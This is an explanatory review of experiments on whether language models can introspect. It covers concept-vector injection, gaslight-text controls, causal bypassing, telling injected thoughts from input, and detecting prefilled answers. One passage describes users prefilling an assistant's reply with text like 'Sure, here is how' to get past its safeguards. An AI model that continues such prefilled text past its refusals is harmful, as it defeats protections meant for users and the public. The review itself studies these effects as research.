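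Their other condition is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". This is close to Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation. A report doesn't count as introspection just because it depends on the model's activations, since everything a model does depends on them. A model that classifies a review as negative uses its activations to do so, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

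They compare what is missing to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model always uses its activations, but to meet the condition it must also represent them, as a reflective program represents its values.

A high detection rate can't answer that question, because it could come from the detector of long activations that they imagine, which follows a very simple rule:

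if |h| > c, output "my activations were altered"

Here |h| is the length of an activation and c is a fixed threshold. The invented activation (1, 4, 0) from earlier has a length of about 4.1. Injecting "bread" at a strength of 2 changes it to (5, 4, 2), which has a length of about 6.7. With c = 5, the rule correctly produces a report when there is an injection and none when there isn't, although nothing in the rule represents an activation as an activation.

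Researchers can test whether a model detects injections only by the length of its activations. A model following this rule would miss an injection that turned (1, 4, 0) into (4, 1, 0), because the length stays the same, and would falsely report an injection when a prompt happened to produce long activations. Existing results already count against a rule based on length alone, since Opus 4.1 rarely reported random vectors and the models that Zou and colleagues tested responded far more to concept vectors than to random vectors of equal length. Those results are still consistent with a rule that responds to certain directions, which could be just as mechanical.

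The condition is demanding because it comes from theories that treat introspection as an inner sense that scans mental states, or as a thought about those states. Other theories hold that people work out their own minds much as they work out other people's, or that they answer "Do I believe it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily meet the standards these other theories set. They also accept that Lindsey defines introspective awareness by what it does, and object mainly to the stronger reading that the term suggests.

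### What passing or failing the test would prove

A person can feel their heart racing without knowing whether coffee or fear caused it. Similarly, a model could monitor its internal state without knowing what caused that state. Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine monitor could represent the content of the model's states "while being oblivious to their provenance". If the gaslight text makes the model's activations represent sushi, a model that reports an injected thought about sushi may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause.

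On an injected trial, the text is ordinary, so whatever the model finds unusual must come from the altered activations. Even if the model senses only that something is unusual, it is sensing something internal. The gaslight results therefore weaken the claim that these reports track interventions on activations in particular, but they leave Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality mostly intact.

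Passing the three-way task wouldn't prove much either. The researchers point out that a model might recognise some signature of injections without representing its own states, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two manipulations apart. A model could also pass with only a general sense that something is odd, because the gaslight text is in plain view. It could answer "prompt manipulation" whenever it reads that it is obsessed with sushi, and "injection" whenever something seems odd but the text looks normal.

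The models failed even at this, which suggests that they didn't combine the two kinds of evidence. One reason may be that they had to begin their answers with a number, so they couldn't reason in writing first. If so, the failure reflects how they reach an answer as much as what they can sense.

Singh and colleagues suggest looking for other uses of the signal and checking how many kinds of abnormality it responds to. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several relevant kinds. By this standard, a model that reacts to both injections and gaslight text isn't necessarily doing badly.

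Research on animals had a similar dispute. Experiments suggested that some animals know when they are uncertain, but critics explained the same behaviour without a representation of uncertainty, and the field needed neural evidence to make progress. Researchers can inspect a language model's computations far more completely than an animal's, so Singh and colleagues think it is realistic to ask for similar evidence for models. They cite the circuit that Macar and colleagues traced in Gemma as a first step.

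In *Latent Introspection*, the model's choices from a list depended on which concept was injected. A general sense of oddity can't explain this either, as the researchers point out in a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*. But the result doesn't answer the gaslight objection, because a text about love could also leave traces of love for the model to find.

### Inferring an injection from surprising text

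A model might also detect an injection by noticing that the conversation looks wrong. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) compares this to seeing the room spinning and inferring that you must be drunk. You have direct access to your state only if you notice that you feel drunk.

They call the inferential route probability matching. A model with "bread" injected expects text about bread. It then finds an ordinary conversation in which it has apparently replied "Ok." and said nothing about bread. One way to measure how unexpected a text is for a model is its surprise in bits:

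surprise = −log₂ p(text)

Suppose a model normally gives "Ok." a probability of 30%, which is a surprise of 1.7 bits. If an injection lowers that probability to 3%, the surprise rises to 5.1 bits. The model could infer from this increase that something has changed its predictions, without any access to the injection itself.

The timing of the injection complicates this example. In the standard procedure, the injection begins just before "Trial 1", after the model has processed "Ok." in its normal state. For the word to register as unexpected, the model would have to attend back to it with altered expectations. The question about injected thoughts could register as unexpected more directly, because the model processes it during the injection.

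To test whether models only judge that the conversation looks odd, Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B while asking them about another model. The prompt contains a transcript in which a researcher explains the experiment to the other model, the other model replies "Ok.", and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought. The transcript ends there, and the model under test must judge whether the researcher injected a thought into the other model. It has no real evidence either way, so any "yes" must be an effect of its own injection. If it only judges whether the conversation looks odd, it should say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself.

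Both models reported injections in the other model only when they had been injected themselves. But with injections at early layers, they reported injections in themselves more often than in the other model. The difference reached 51 percentage points for Qwen (layer 25, strength 6) but only 15 points for Llama (layer 40, strength 7). With injections at layers 65 to 75, Qwen's reports about the other model rose steeply, and at the highest strengths they outnumbered its reports about itself.

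Qwen named the right concept most often at layers where it also made many baseless reports about the other model. Its correct naming peaked at layer 70, while its reports about itself exceeded those about the other model by the most around layer 30. A researcher who chose the layer with the most correct names, as Lindsey's scoring encourages, might therefore choose one where the "yes" is least trustworthy.

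Lederman and Mahowald found evidence against one possible explanation for the gap at early layers, that models are simply more likely to attribute strange states to themselves than to others. To test for this "modesty bias", they replaced "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Blood.", which makes the conversation look odd even without an injection. If models inferred injections from odd text and had this bias, they should make more false reports about themselves than about others. But when there was no injection, the models sometimes reported one in the other model and never in themselves.

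Under the theory, mentioning the concept should also have made the conversation less surprising to an injected model, and so reduced its reports. The models named the right concept more often, as expected when the word is already in the text, but their reports about themselves did not become less frequent. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models had two mechanisms, probability matching and direct access.

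In a later version of the paper, the researchers lost confidence in the claim of direct access. The prompt about the other model had been much longer than the standard one, so they wrote equally long prompts that asked the model about itself. These presented the transcript as a conversation with "yourself". Qwen's reports about itself at early layers fell to about the same low level as its reports about others, so prompt length seemed to have produced most of the original gap between the two.

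Lederman and Mahowald then tried a short prompt in which a researcher speaks to "you, Qwen" and to a separate participant called "Chat", and asks Qwen about thoughts injected into Chat. Qwen reported injections in Chat much more often than it had reported them in another participant before, though often still less than in itself. This gap is some evidence for direct access, but they give it limited weight because small changes to the prompt can affect the results so much and because the role of "Chat" was unfamiliar to the model.

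In the later version, they also reinterpret the reports about the other model as suggesting a bias towards "yes" for claims presented in this format. They found a related effect when they told the model that they could give it visual images, hands, a sense of touch or a view of the user's face, and then asked whether it had them. Injections made it somewhat more willing to affirm such experiences, though it affirmed injected thoughts more readily. Injection therefore seems to make the model more open to unusual claims about itself in general, which probably accounts for some of its correct reports.

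### When the injection causes the report directly

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett describe causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It is a possible problem in nearly all experiments in which researchers alter a model and then ask it about the change, because the intervention can produce an accurate report by a path that doesn't run through the altered state.

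A hint in a prompt is another example, besides injections. The hint may influence the model's reasoning and also lead the model to mention it in its answer. A reader would take this as an honest account of what influenced the model. But the model might have mentioned the hint just because it was in the text, and would have done so even if it had ignored the hint when reasoning.

An injected vector might directly promote the model's answer without the model noticing the injection. This is a more plausible explanation for naming the concept than for detecting the injection, since the vector for "bread" could simply make the word "bread" more likely. To explain detection, the same vector would have to promote a claim about injected thoughts. The vectors for hundreds of unrelated concepts would have to do this too, without promoting that claim in answers to other questions.

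In Gemma, restoring the features that support "no" reduced detection far more than it reduced naming of the injected concept. Most of Gemma's reports of an injection therefore depend on processing that is largely unnecessary for naming the concept, so they can't come mainly from the vector directly making the word "yes" more likely.

Whether the experiment fully rules out a bypass depends on what the report is supposed to describe. If it is supposed to describe just the altered activation, there is nothing to bypass, because the report clearly depends on that activation. If it is supposed to describe a thought about bread, the injection might disturb the circuit and produce a "yes" without the model having any such thought.

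Experiments without injections face the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett, Morris and two others as the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for instance between two flats. Each person gave random weights to five features of the options, and these weights never appeared in the training data. When asked in a fresh conversation, the models reported weights that correlated with the ones driving their choices (0.54 and 0.50). They could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because that conversation didn't include them, and untrained models could not guess the weights.

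But the training that gave the models their preferences may also have stored facts about those preferences. The models could then have recalled these facts without examining how they choose. The researchers raise this possibility. Injection avoids this problem because it alters the model's activations for a single trial and leaves its parameters unchanged, so the model can't have learned about the injection beforehand.

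A comment on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out that people are subject to causal bypassing too, because they often describe their mental states from theory instead of observation. So even if some of a model's reports bypass the state they describe, others may not. But the comparison also means that a report that merely sounds right is weaker evidence of introspection, whether it comes from a person or a model.

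### Whether training gives a model any reason to introspect

How much evidence of introspection we should demand depends on how likely it was to begin with. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues that a model trained to predict other people's text gains nothing by examining itself. A commenter finds this too simple, because the internet contains many examples of people introspecting, and a base model learns to predict what they write. The commenter calls this "training in acting" and says it doesn't by itself teach introspection. But if a model's thought processes were close enough to a human's, accurate introspection might be the shortest way to imitate a person who introspects. A model would gain less from introspecting if its processes were less like a human's.

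The argument concerns pre-training, and it fits the finding that the base models researchers tested could not tell injected trials from controls. It applies less to post-training, after which detection appears. An assistant that avoids unfounded claims could benefit from an internal sign of whether it has grounds for a claim, but no one has shown that developers' training rewards having one.

The argument also can't show that models fail to detect injections, because some clearly succeed without being trained to. But if the mechanism they use developed for some other purpose, it is more likely to be a general response to unusual processing than a dedicated monitor of the model's own thoughts. The argument therefore gives some support to the reading that Singh and colleagues favour.

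### A year of results re-tested

In December 2026, Shiller published a survey of these experiments for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. He reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results several rival hypotheses could explain without introspection. He also examined how a model's correct answers relate to its tendency to deny having mental states because it identifies as an AI.

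These denials can hide a detection, as the experiments on weakened refusal suggest. They also make a model look accurate on control trials, since a model that denies everything about its mind will never report an injection that didn't happen. If an injection disrupts this habit, the model will say "yes" on injected trials and "no" on controls, which researchers take as a sign of introspection. A false positive rate of zero is therefore weaker evidence of introspection in a model with a strong habit of denial than in one that talks freely about its inner life.

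Shiller concludes that these and other complicating factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection", though he doesn't say that models can't introspect. His conclusion rests on his stated assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. Someone who thought introspection likely from the start could accept all of his rival explanations as partial causes and still believe that introspection explains some of the results.

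The models most likely to have the ability are the ones outsiders can't examine. An explanation of Gemma's or Qwen's answers might not apply to Claude, but it removes the reason to treat Claude's similar answers as special. Shiller places the burden of proof on the researchers with special access. They could begin with the tests that open-weight models had trouble with, by giving Claude the three-way task and asking it about injections in another model with a prompt of the same length.

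## Telling an injected thought from the text being read

In the gaslight test, Singh and colleagues found that models often mistake manipulative text for an injection. A model could also mistake an injection for text. Because concept vectors come from activations on text, injecting the vector for "bread" may recreate part of what happens when the model reads the word, so the model may process the prompt as if "bread" were in it. If the model then says it is thinking about bread, it may only be reporting a word it hallucinated in the prompt.

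Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for how people tell what they saw from what they imagined. The second experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether Claude models can similarly tell an injected thought from a sentence they are reading.

### One sentence and two requests

Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens, but not over the instruction or the answer. In one run, he asked the model to say "what word you think about when you read the line below". In a separate run with the same sentence and concept, he asked it to repeat the line. Both requests ended with "Answer immediately." He used 50 random pairings of a sentence with one of the 50 concepts from the detection experiment, at injection strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

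Suppose the sentence is "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and the concept is "bread", both from Lindsey's lists. The answers in this table are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Injection | Word the model thinks about | Model's copy of the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | "Tilted" | The painting hung crookedly on the wall. | Fails on the thought |
| Suitable | "Bread" | The painting hung crookedly on the wall. | Succeeds |
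| Too strong | "Bread" | The bread hung crookedly on the wall. | Fails on the copy |

The model succeeds on a pair only if both answers are right. The copy must contain the whole sentence word for word, though capitalization doesn't matter. To score the answer about the thought, Lindsey gave it to Claude Sonnet 4 with a list of ten concepts, the injected one and nine others chosen at random. Sonnet 4 picked the concept most related to the answer. A model that copied every sentence correctly but was unaffected by the injection would succeed on about 10% of pairs.

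The judge has to pick something from the list, so a loosely related answer can count as a success. If the model answered "kitchen" and nothing else on the list had to do with food, the judge would probably pick "bread". A success therefore shows that the injection moved the answer towards the concept, but not always that the model named it.

All the models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 gave both answers correctly at intermediate strengths within a range of layers. Its best layer was the same as in the detection experiment, about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey suggests that the two abilities may therefore share a mechanism. But he used the same vectors in both experiments, so injection may work best at that layer because it represents concepts clearly.

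As in the detection experiment, Lindsey compared each model at its best layer and injection strength. If he had tried 100 independent settings, a model with a true success rate of 10% would have had about a 61% chance of getting 11 or more of 50 pairs right in at least one. A best score of around 20% would be weak evidence on its own. Opus 4.1's success across neighbouring settings is harder to attribute to chance.

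### How attention could keep the two apart

Lindsey suggests that the two requests make the model use different attention heads, which fetch different information from the same sentence. Heads in early layers may fetch the written words, while heads in later layers may fetch more abstract information, including the injected concept. Alternatively, both kinds of information may be in the same layers but along different directions.

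The second possibility works because a head doesn't read everything in an activation. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix W that picks out some directions and ignores others. After an injection, it fetches

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

If the head ignores the direction of the concept vector v, then Wv is zero and the head fetches the same information as before.

Suppose an activation had two numbers, the first for the written word and the second for the topic. If the activation for "painting" is (4, 1) and the "bread" vector is (0, 2), an injection at strength 2 gives (4, 5). A head that reads only the first number still gets 4 and can copy "painting", while a head that reads only the second gets 5 instead of 1. A real "bread" vector would probably change both numbers. If it were (0.5, 2), a strength of 2 would raise the first number from 4 to 5, and a strength of 8 would raise it to 8. This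 could explain why very strong injections disrupt copying.

If copying relies on early layers, a correct copy is weaker evidence that the model can tell an injected thought from the text. An injection two thirds of the way through the model leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so attention heads there would retrieve the original words whatever concept Lindsey injected.

Separate research supports the idea that models have two ways of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open-weight models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found some heads that copy text one token at a time and others that copy the meaning of a whole word. To find the second kind, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They looked for heads that raise the probability of "ax" when the model is about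 to produce "w", which suggests that these heads carry the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with its average output on other text. Without its main token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could still translate words but could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder; one patient with it read "canary" as "parrot". Without the meaning-copying heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text exactly.

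These results show that different heads can fetch the wording and the meaning of the same text, as Lindsey's explanation requires. But they don't support his suggestion about early and late layers. The meaning-copying heads were mostly in early-to-middle layers, while the token-copying heads were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. If Claude is similar, some of its copying uses activations that the injection has altered, so a correct copy is better evidence that the model keeps wording and meaning separate. Feucht and colleagues did not inject concepts, however, so their work doesn't show how Claude performs Lindsey's task.

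Lindsey isn't surprised that such heads exist. He is more interested in how the model uses the instruction to select the right ones, though he adds that models must do this all the time. This case differs only in that the instruction refers to the model's thoughts. He suggests that models may have developed this ability by learning to predict what characters in a text think and how they would describe those thoughts.

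### What the two answers leave open

Lindsey calls the result "not particularly surprising", because earlier research had found that middle and late layers represent more abstract information than the words themselves. He regards it as proof that the ability exists, not as evidence of how general it is. The Opus models did substantially worse when he removed "Answer immediately" from the prompt, although he reports this only as an informal observation.

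Part of that drop may come from models answering in the wrong form rather than failing to retrieve the concept. Lindsey cut off the answer about the thought after five tokens, so a model that began with "When I read this line" would run out of space before naming a word. He also left out the helpful-only variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 because they didn't follow the required format.

The question about the thought is also much easier than the detection question. The model only has to produce a word, and the injection supplies one, as in Lindsey's "love" example. The model doesn't have to report anything unusual. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a similar request, for the first word that comes to mind, as a control. The injection stops before the model answers, so attention has to carry the concept forward from the sentence. But an attention head that normally retrieves a sentence's topic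 could do this without anything in the model representing "bread" as a thought.

One test would be to ask the model what the line is about. If it also answered "bread" to that question, the injected concept would be part of how it understood the sentence, and asking it for a thought would not give it access to anything separate from the text.

A correct copy shows that the model still has access to the words, but not that the injection left its understanding of them unchanged. A model can copy text without using its meaning, as it must when it copies nonsense, so it could repeat the line about the painting perfectly while treating it as a line about bread.

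Another limitation is that the experiment uses two separate runs. The model has to report only the injected concept in one run and only the sentence in the other. It never has to report both and say which is which, so the experiment doesn't show that it can distinguish them at the same time.

Zou and colleagues provide better evidence that an injection differs from a hallucinated word. In their word control, models rarely mistook a written concept name for an injection. The researchers injected concepts at very early layers (the first in Llama and Gemma, the fourth in Qwen), where an injected concept should be most likely to pass for a written word. However, their injections were very strong, and weaker ones could be easier to mistake for text.

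### Asking for both in one answer

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can distinguish an injected thought from its input within one answer, using images instead of sentences as the input. The model had to say what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. In their standard prompt, they told the model that an injected thought is separate from the image.

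They first showed Gemma3-27B a blank grey image and injected a concept while it answered. It reported the concept only as a thought on 35% of trials, but on 23% it reported seeing the concept in the image. When they doubled the injection strength, it reported seeing the concept on 51% of trials.

Gemma did much worse when the image showed an unrelated object than when it was blank. It usually named the object correctly, but it reported an injection on only 15% of trials, down from 45%, and correctly reported the injected concept as a thought on only 3%. With injections four layers earlier, it identified both the object and the thought on 9% of trials. In one of these, it said it saw a laptop and that the injected thought was about an airplane. Other models may behave differently, since a visible object raised the share of correctly reported thoughts in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 7% to 16%.

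Gemma's answers also depended on the prompt and on where the researchers injected the concept.

| Test with a blank image | Concept reported only as a thought | Concept reported as visible |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, injection during the answer | 35% | 23% |
| The same, without the sentence that separates thoughts from the image | 10% | 65% |
| An introduction adapted from Lindsey's, injection during the answer | 0% | 52% |
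| Standard prompt, injection over the image tokens at layer 21 | 0% | 47% |

The last row is closest to Lindsey's experiment because the vector covers the material the model is asked about. Here Gemma does mistake an injection for something it sees. In one example, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. But it can notice some disturbances at the image tokens, since strong random vectors there led it to report an injection on up to 46% of trials.

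Gemma's mistake is understandable because the researchers had made these vectors from its activations on pictures of the concepts, so later layers received information much like what a real picture would provide. When the researchers used vectors made from text, as Lindsey did, Gemma didn't report the concept as either visible or a thought. The results therefore don't show that Claude would mistake an injected concept for part of a sentence.

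Whether a model seems to confuse an injected concept with its input can depend on the question it is asked. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts over the image tokens of 108 photographs that did not show those concepts. When they asked Gemma for a caption, it mentioned the injected concept in 87% of cases, and never did so without an injection. When they asked whether the object was in the image, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated or random vectors had a similar effect. A researcher who asked only the yes-or-no question would have missed most of the change. Lindsey's copying task could fail to reveal a change for the same reason, so a stronger version of his experiment would also ask the model to summarise the sentence.

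## Prefilled answers and changing what a model takes itself to have intended

The third experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* begins like the sentence-copying task. Lindsey gives the model a sentence and asks what word it thinks about when reading it. But he then fills in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if the model had said it, and asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually says it was an accident. If he injects the "bread" vector over the sentence, the model more often says that it meant the word.

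In the first two experiments, Lindsey asks models directly about their thoughts. The question here is about an ordinary mistake, which a model might have its own reasons to check for. Lindsey therefore presents the result as a case of models introspecting naturally, to do something useful.

### Why models disown words they did not write

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers that show who wrote each part. Anyone who controls that text can add words to the assistant's part, and the model will continue from there. Researchers often do this for convenience, as in the forced identification test. Some users do it to get around a model's safeguards, because a model that would refuse a request may continue an answer that already begins "Sure, here is how".

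Developers train models to resist this tactic. According to Lindsey, the Assistant has become fairly good at noticing out-of-character output and turning away from it.

That skill need not involve introspection. "Bread" is a strange response to a sentence about a crooked painting, and anyone reading the transcript could tell that something had gone wrong. The model's usual apology is therefore weak evidence that it can access its own states. Testing for that access requires changing only the activations and keeping the transcript the same.

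### The "bread" test

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word, with injection strengths from 1 to 16. He measured the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model says the word was an accident, under three conditions. He injected nothing in the first, the concept matching the prefilled word in the second, and a different, random concept in the third. The third condition tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Both injections covered only the sentence's tokens.

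Lindsey calls this injection retroactive, but the model still processes the whole conversation in order. The vector changes the model's representation of the sentence before the model reaches the prefilled word and the question about it.

To compare models, Lindsey took the lower of the two control rates and subtracted the rate with the matching concept. If a model apologised on 90% of trials without an injection, 84% with a random concept and 50% with the matching one, the effect would be 34 percentage points. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

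Some of the smaller reductions may be luck, because Lindsey again reports each model's best result over all layers and strengths. Using the lower control rate only partly offsets this. In Opus 4.1, the reduction appeared across a range of layers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the reason was plausible and the model stated it confidently. In the other, the "bread" example, the model seemed to recognise that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey still counted this response as accepting the word because the model had first claimed to have meant it.

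In studies of choice blindness, people similarly defend a choice they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted these studies to fifteen language models by telling each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected. But the original choice remained in the conversation, so the model could correct the mistake by rereading it. In Lindsey's test, the transcript contains no record of what the model would have said.

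The prefill test meets Lindsey's internality criterion, since the text is identical in all three conditions. It fits his accuracy criterion awkwardly, because a successful injection makes the model wrongly report that it chose a word Lindsey chose. At most, the report is accurate about the state that the injection created.

The experiment also has no trials in which the model chose the word itself. A model that apologised whenever someone asked whether it had made a mistake would apologise in every trial without recognising any prefills. The drop in apologies after a matching injection would still need an explanation, but the apology rate alone doesn't show how well a model can tell its own words from someone else's.

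### A stored prediction or a fresh calculation

A model predicts the next word even when someone else has already supplied it. If the prefilled word is "bread", the model still computes a prediction at the token just before it, and the software ignores that prediction. The intermediate results of the computation stay in the cache, where the model can use them when it processes later tokens.

The model could therefore answer Lindsey's question by looking up what it had been about to say and comparing that with "bread". Lindsey calls this introspecting on a stored "intention", meaning a representation of the predicted output. Alternatively, the model could ignore its earlier prediction and work out from the sentence what it would have said. Similarly, a person asked about a slip of the tongue could remember what they meant to say, or reason that they would never have said "bread" about a painting.

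Lindsey adds that the two are ends of a spectrum, since a model can attend to anything from the raw words to a nearly finished prediction. He thinks the results show that some models, particularly Opus 4 and 4.1, rely on cached predictions.

He proposes "concordance heads", attention heads that check whether two things agree, as a possible mechanism. The query would represent the word in the answer, and the key would represent the word the model had intended. In an invented example, the query and key each have two numbers, the first for bread and the second for pictures. The query for "bread" is (3, 0), and the key from the painting sentence is (0, 2). Their dot product is 0, so the head finds no match and the model apologises. If an injection changes the key to (2, 2), the dot product rises to 6, and the model accepts the word.

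Lindsey suggests that such a check would have been useful in training, which makes it less puzzling than a detector for injections. Knowing whether the last word was likely helps a model predict the next one and helps an assistant spot a prefill. But he did not trace the heads in Claude. Finding the proposed head also wouldn't show which account is right, because it would detect the same match if the sentence were simply about bread, whether or not the model had planned to say so.

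### Whether the controls exclude a fresh calculation

Injecting "bread" over the sentence changes what a fresh calculation would use. If the model goes back to the sentence and finds it related to bread, it can reasonably conclude that it would have said "bread". It would then accept the word without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey's controls rule out some versions of this explanation, but not all.

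The results with random concepts show that the injected concept has to match the prefilled word. Both accounts predict this, because a sentence that seems to be about volcanoes gives the model no more reason to say "bread" than the original sentence did.

Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence while the injection was active. It could, so the injection had not simply overwritten the words, and a calculation that used only the exact words should have given the same result as before. But models can copy text without using its meaning, so a new calculation that used the altered meaning would still favour "bread".

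In the timing control, Lindsey injected the concept over the question that follows the prefill instead of over the sentence, and this had no similar effect. The result rules out the simple explanation that the model treats any word as intentional if its concept is active when the model answers. It doesn't rule out that the model works out its answer afresh when asked, because the activations over the sentence were unaltered in this control, so a fresh calculation from them would lead to the usual apology.

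In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest for injections slightly past the middle of the model. Injections two thirds of the way through, which worked best in the first two experiments, were not effective. Lindsey concludes from this difference that models use different mechanisms to report a thought and to check it against their output.

The request for a word is the same as in the sentence-copying task, where injecting at the later layer worked best for making Opus 4.1 answer with the injected concept while still copying the sentence. An injection at that layer can evidently change the word the model would produce without changing whether it accepts a prefilled word as its own. This is hard to explain if the model compares the prefilled word with its finished prediction. Perhaps the heads that make the comparison lie between the two layers, where the later injection can't affect them. They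 would then be reading an intermediate result, such as a topic the model is considering. Whether to call that an early intention or an interpretation of the sentence is partly a matter of definition.

A better test would inject the concept only at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first word. The model would then find nothing about bread if it reread the sentence. If it still accepted the prefilled word, it would have to be using something stored at that token.

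### Swapping the model's record of the question

In a later paper, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B with whole opening phrases instead of single words. They told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer a question, analyse its answer and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

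The questions came in pairs, one leaving the topic open ("Think of a food") and the other specifying it ("Describe haggis"). The researchers could then replace the cached keys and values for one question with those for the other, while leaving the answer as it was.

In one direction, the model chose its own food and correctly reported that its answer had not been prefilled. When the researchers swapped in the cache from the haggis question, the model said that someone had prefilled its answer. This worked for all eight pairs at some point in the answer, and for five when the swap took effect from the first token.

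In the other direction, the researchers asked the model for any food, for example, and started its answer with "Haggis is". They used the five pairs for which the model reliably noticed such a prefill, giving "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. Swapping in the cache from the question about haggis lowered this to 16% for the pair about chemical elements and below 1% for the other four.

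The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer, just as the model began its analysis. By then the model had processed the whole answer with the original cache. It must therefore compare the answer with the earlier material when it gives its verdict, instead of relying only on a judgement it made while writing.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intent at the tokens of the question and compares the answer with it. But the swap replaces the model's whole record of the question, including the fact that the user asked about haggis. It would therefore also change the verdict of a model that reread the question and worked out what it would have said. The experiment shows when the comparison happens, but it is no better than the "bread" test at distinguishing a stored intention from one worked out afterward.

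The swaps reversed verdicts without changing a word of the text that the model was judging, which also gives reason to doubt the explanations that models offer. In one transcript, Llama justified a correct "prefilled" verdict by saying that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. The system prompt had suggested looking for such changes in style.

### Surprise without a report

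A model can also react to a prefill without reporting it. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about its next token. Each of five chat models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading answers by the other four. Llama's base model showed no such difference. Llama's chat model stayed more uncertain through the rest of an answer when the opening phrase conflicted with the topic it would have chosen.

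Part of the explanation is how surprising each new token is. If H is the entropy before a token and S is the surprise of that token, the relative change in entropy is roughly

ΔH/H = a × (S − H)/H + β

Here a and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. With the invented values a = 0.5, β = −0.2 and H = 1, a token with a surprise of 3 raises the entropy by 80%, while one with a surprise of 1, exactly as expected, lowers it by 20%. In the real data, β was strongly negative in chat format and near zero elsewhere, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even when its text is no more predictable than expected. Pushing the activations towards a representation of high surprise also raised the entropy, which suggests that the model uses this representation.

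Llama's stated verdict doesn't seem to depend on the same signal. The researchers split the effect of the cache swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part at right angles to them. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. Llama therefore seems to have at least two ways of responding to foreign text, only one of which leads to a report.

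Models may also mark text as their own while they read it, which would require neither a stored intention nor a fresh calculation. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this chat model could tell its own writing from human writing, while its base model could not. They then identified a vector related to authorship, and could make the model accept or deny that it had written a text by adding the vector as the model read it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models mark their own messages in their internal representations, and that no model without such a mark recognised its messages.

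This suggests another explanation of the "bread" result. Claude processes the prefilled word after the altered sentence, so the word may seem less foreign and Claude may immediately mark it as its own. The timing control also fits this explanation, because an injection after the prefill comes too late to affect the mark. The late swaps are evidence against this explanation for Llama, but nobody has tried them on Claude.

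### Prefills that could pass for the model's own

A random word is easy to spot as a prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used answers that a model could plausibly have given in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model made the same choice across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

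Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the researchers put them. Unlike Lindsey, they also ran trials without a prefill. The model never disowned its text in those trials, so when it did disown text, that was evidence of a prefill. With the most helpful prompt they measured, it flagged 95% of the prefills placed in its reasoning.

The researchers also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other.

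| Where the researchers put the text | Flagged it but went along with it | Went back to its preference without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

The last row is closest to Lindsey's set-up, and there the model corrected course without disowning the text far more often than it disowned the text but went along with it. A fresh calculation would explain this well, because a model with a stable preference for indie games will tend to choose them again when asked again, whatever its earlier answer was. But Wang and colleagues studied only behaviour, so they cannot say which mechanism was responsible.

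Flagging and resistance also depended on different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. Style also seems to matter in longer texts. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six models find the part of their own story that a model had edited. The models did better than chance, but their accuracy varied substantially with the pairing of writer and editor.

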